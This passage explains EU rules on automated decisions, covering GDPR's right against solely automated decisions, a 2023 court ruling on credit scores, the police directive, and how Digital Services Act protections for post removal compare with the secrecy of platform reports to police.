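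The EU's general data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A risk score that a police force followed almost automatically would raise a similar question, but a separate directive governs the police. It allows automated decisions that harm people only if a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

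The Digital Services Act gives users stronger rights when a platform removes a post or suspends an account. The platform has to explain its reasons and state whether it used automation. Users then have at least six months to complain, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone.

Users do not have the same rights when a platform reports them to the police. The Act requires platforms to alert the authorities promptly when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It sets no minimum probability for that suspicion and does not require the platform to tell the user about the report. Secrecy can be necessary, since a warning might prompt a real attacker to act sooner or destroy evidence. But it also means that a user reported for a joke about a shooting can have no chance to explain it before the police arrive, even though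 they can challenge the joke's removal from the platform.
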